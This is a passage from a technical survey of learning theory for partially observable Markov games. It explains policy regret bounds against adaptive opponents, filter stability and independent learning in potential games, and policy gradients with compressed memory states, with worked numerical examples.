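Regret against the value of the game also doesn't account for how an opponent might react to a change of policy. Suppose a player and her opponent can each cooperate or defect. Each earns 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 1 and the other earns nothing. The opponent always repeats what the player did in the previous episode. A player who always defects earns 0.2 per episode and has no ordinary regret, because cooperating with a defector would have earned her nothing. But if she had always cooperated, the opponent would have cooperated too, and she would have earned 0.6.

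*Policy regret* counts this loss of 0.4. It compares the player's results with those of the best fixed policy, including the responses that policy would have caused. Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, proves that it can grow as slowly as $\sqrt T$ over $T$ episodes under these main assumptions:

- The opponent's behaviour depends only on the player's last $m$ policies, and small changes in how the player appears to the opponent cause only small changes in the response.
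- The player's *own* observations over the next $\kappa$ steps reveal differences between possible rules of the game. This excludes the house with alarms, where what she sees does not depend on the alarms unless the opponent reacts to them.
- The true game and the opponent's way of responding belong to a known class of models, and every possible episode has a probability that is not too close to zero.

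The algorithm again chooses an optimistic policy from a set of plausible models, but it changes policy rarely. After each change, it discards the first $m-1$ episodes, in which the opponent is still reacting to earlier policies. It then keeps the new policy for a period whose maximum length doubles each time, ending the period early if the data contradict the model that made the policy look good. Without this test, a badly chosen policy could run for a constant fraction of all episodes.

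The bound also contains $\sqrt{d_E}$, where $d_E$ is the eluder dimension, the complexity measure used earlier for general function classes. If the policies depend only on the last $\kappa$ steps, $d_E$ includes a term of order $HS^2AB(O_AO_B)^\kappa$, where $O_A$ and $O_B$ are the numbers of possible observations for the player and her opponent. With ten possible observations each and $\kappa=3$, the factor $(O_AO_B)^\kappa$ is a million.

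Arora also proves a lower bound of order $\sqrt{d_ET}$, so the dependence on $T$ and $d_E$ can't be improved. The proof uses a two-step game with a visible state and an opponent who has only one action, so it doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from hidden states or from an opponent who adapts.

### Short memories in potential games

The methods so far either search through enormous sets of policies or require players to share information. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) avoids both in a narrower class of games. Each player has a local state that only she can influence and that she observes imperfectly, while the rewards depend on everyone's states and actions. For example, devices might each manage their own queue but share a radio channel. The rewards must also make the game a potential game.

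The central assumption is *filter stability*. Suppose two people start with different beliefs about the hidden state and then see the same action and observation. Their beliefs must move closer together by a factor of at least $1-\rho$ at every step. Old information then matters less and less, so a player can treat her last $m$ observations and the actions between them as if they were the state. An $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium of this simplified game is a Nash equilibrium of the original game up to an error of

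$$\varepsilon+8H^2(1-\rho)^{m-1}.$$

In a 100-step game with $\rho=1/2$, remembering only the last 21 steps keeps the added error below 0.1. With two actions and two observations, a player has about $2\times10^{12}$ possible full-length memories, compared with $8\times10^{59}$ complete histories by the end of the game.

The players learn independently and never communicate. In each round, they play many episodes with their current policies, occasionally choosing random actions. Each player estimates the value of each of her actions after each recent history and shifts her policy slightly towards the best actions. Learning this way takes quasi-polynomial numbers of samples and computations, which don't grow exponentially with the number of players.

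Two further assumptions help the players collect enough data. Every observation must have at least a minimum probability in every state, and the players' policies during learning must visit the histories that their best responses would visit. The second is a reachability assumption in a new form. Jordan and Kamgarpour list it as a limitation because it concerns the policies the algorithm happens to produce. The theorem guarantees only that at least one of the policies produced during learning is an approximate equilibrium, and it does not identify which.

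Yang and Doan (2026), in *Internal State-Based Policy Gradient Methods for Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, allow players to influence one another's states but require them to share some of their information. Each player compresses what she knows into a fixed number of memory states and improves her policy by a gradient method. After $T$ updates, the average gain from deviating is of order $1/\sqrt T$ plus an error that does not shrink with more training. This error depends on the distance between beliefs based on the compressed memory and beliefs based on all the shared information. When the distance is small, the error bound is proportional to its square root, so a distance 100 times smaller reduces the bound only by a factor of ten. The theorem assumes that players know exactly how much better or worse each action is than their current policy, so it bounds the number of updates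 needed but not the number of episodes.
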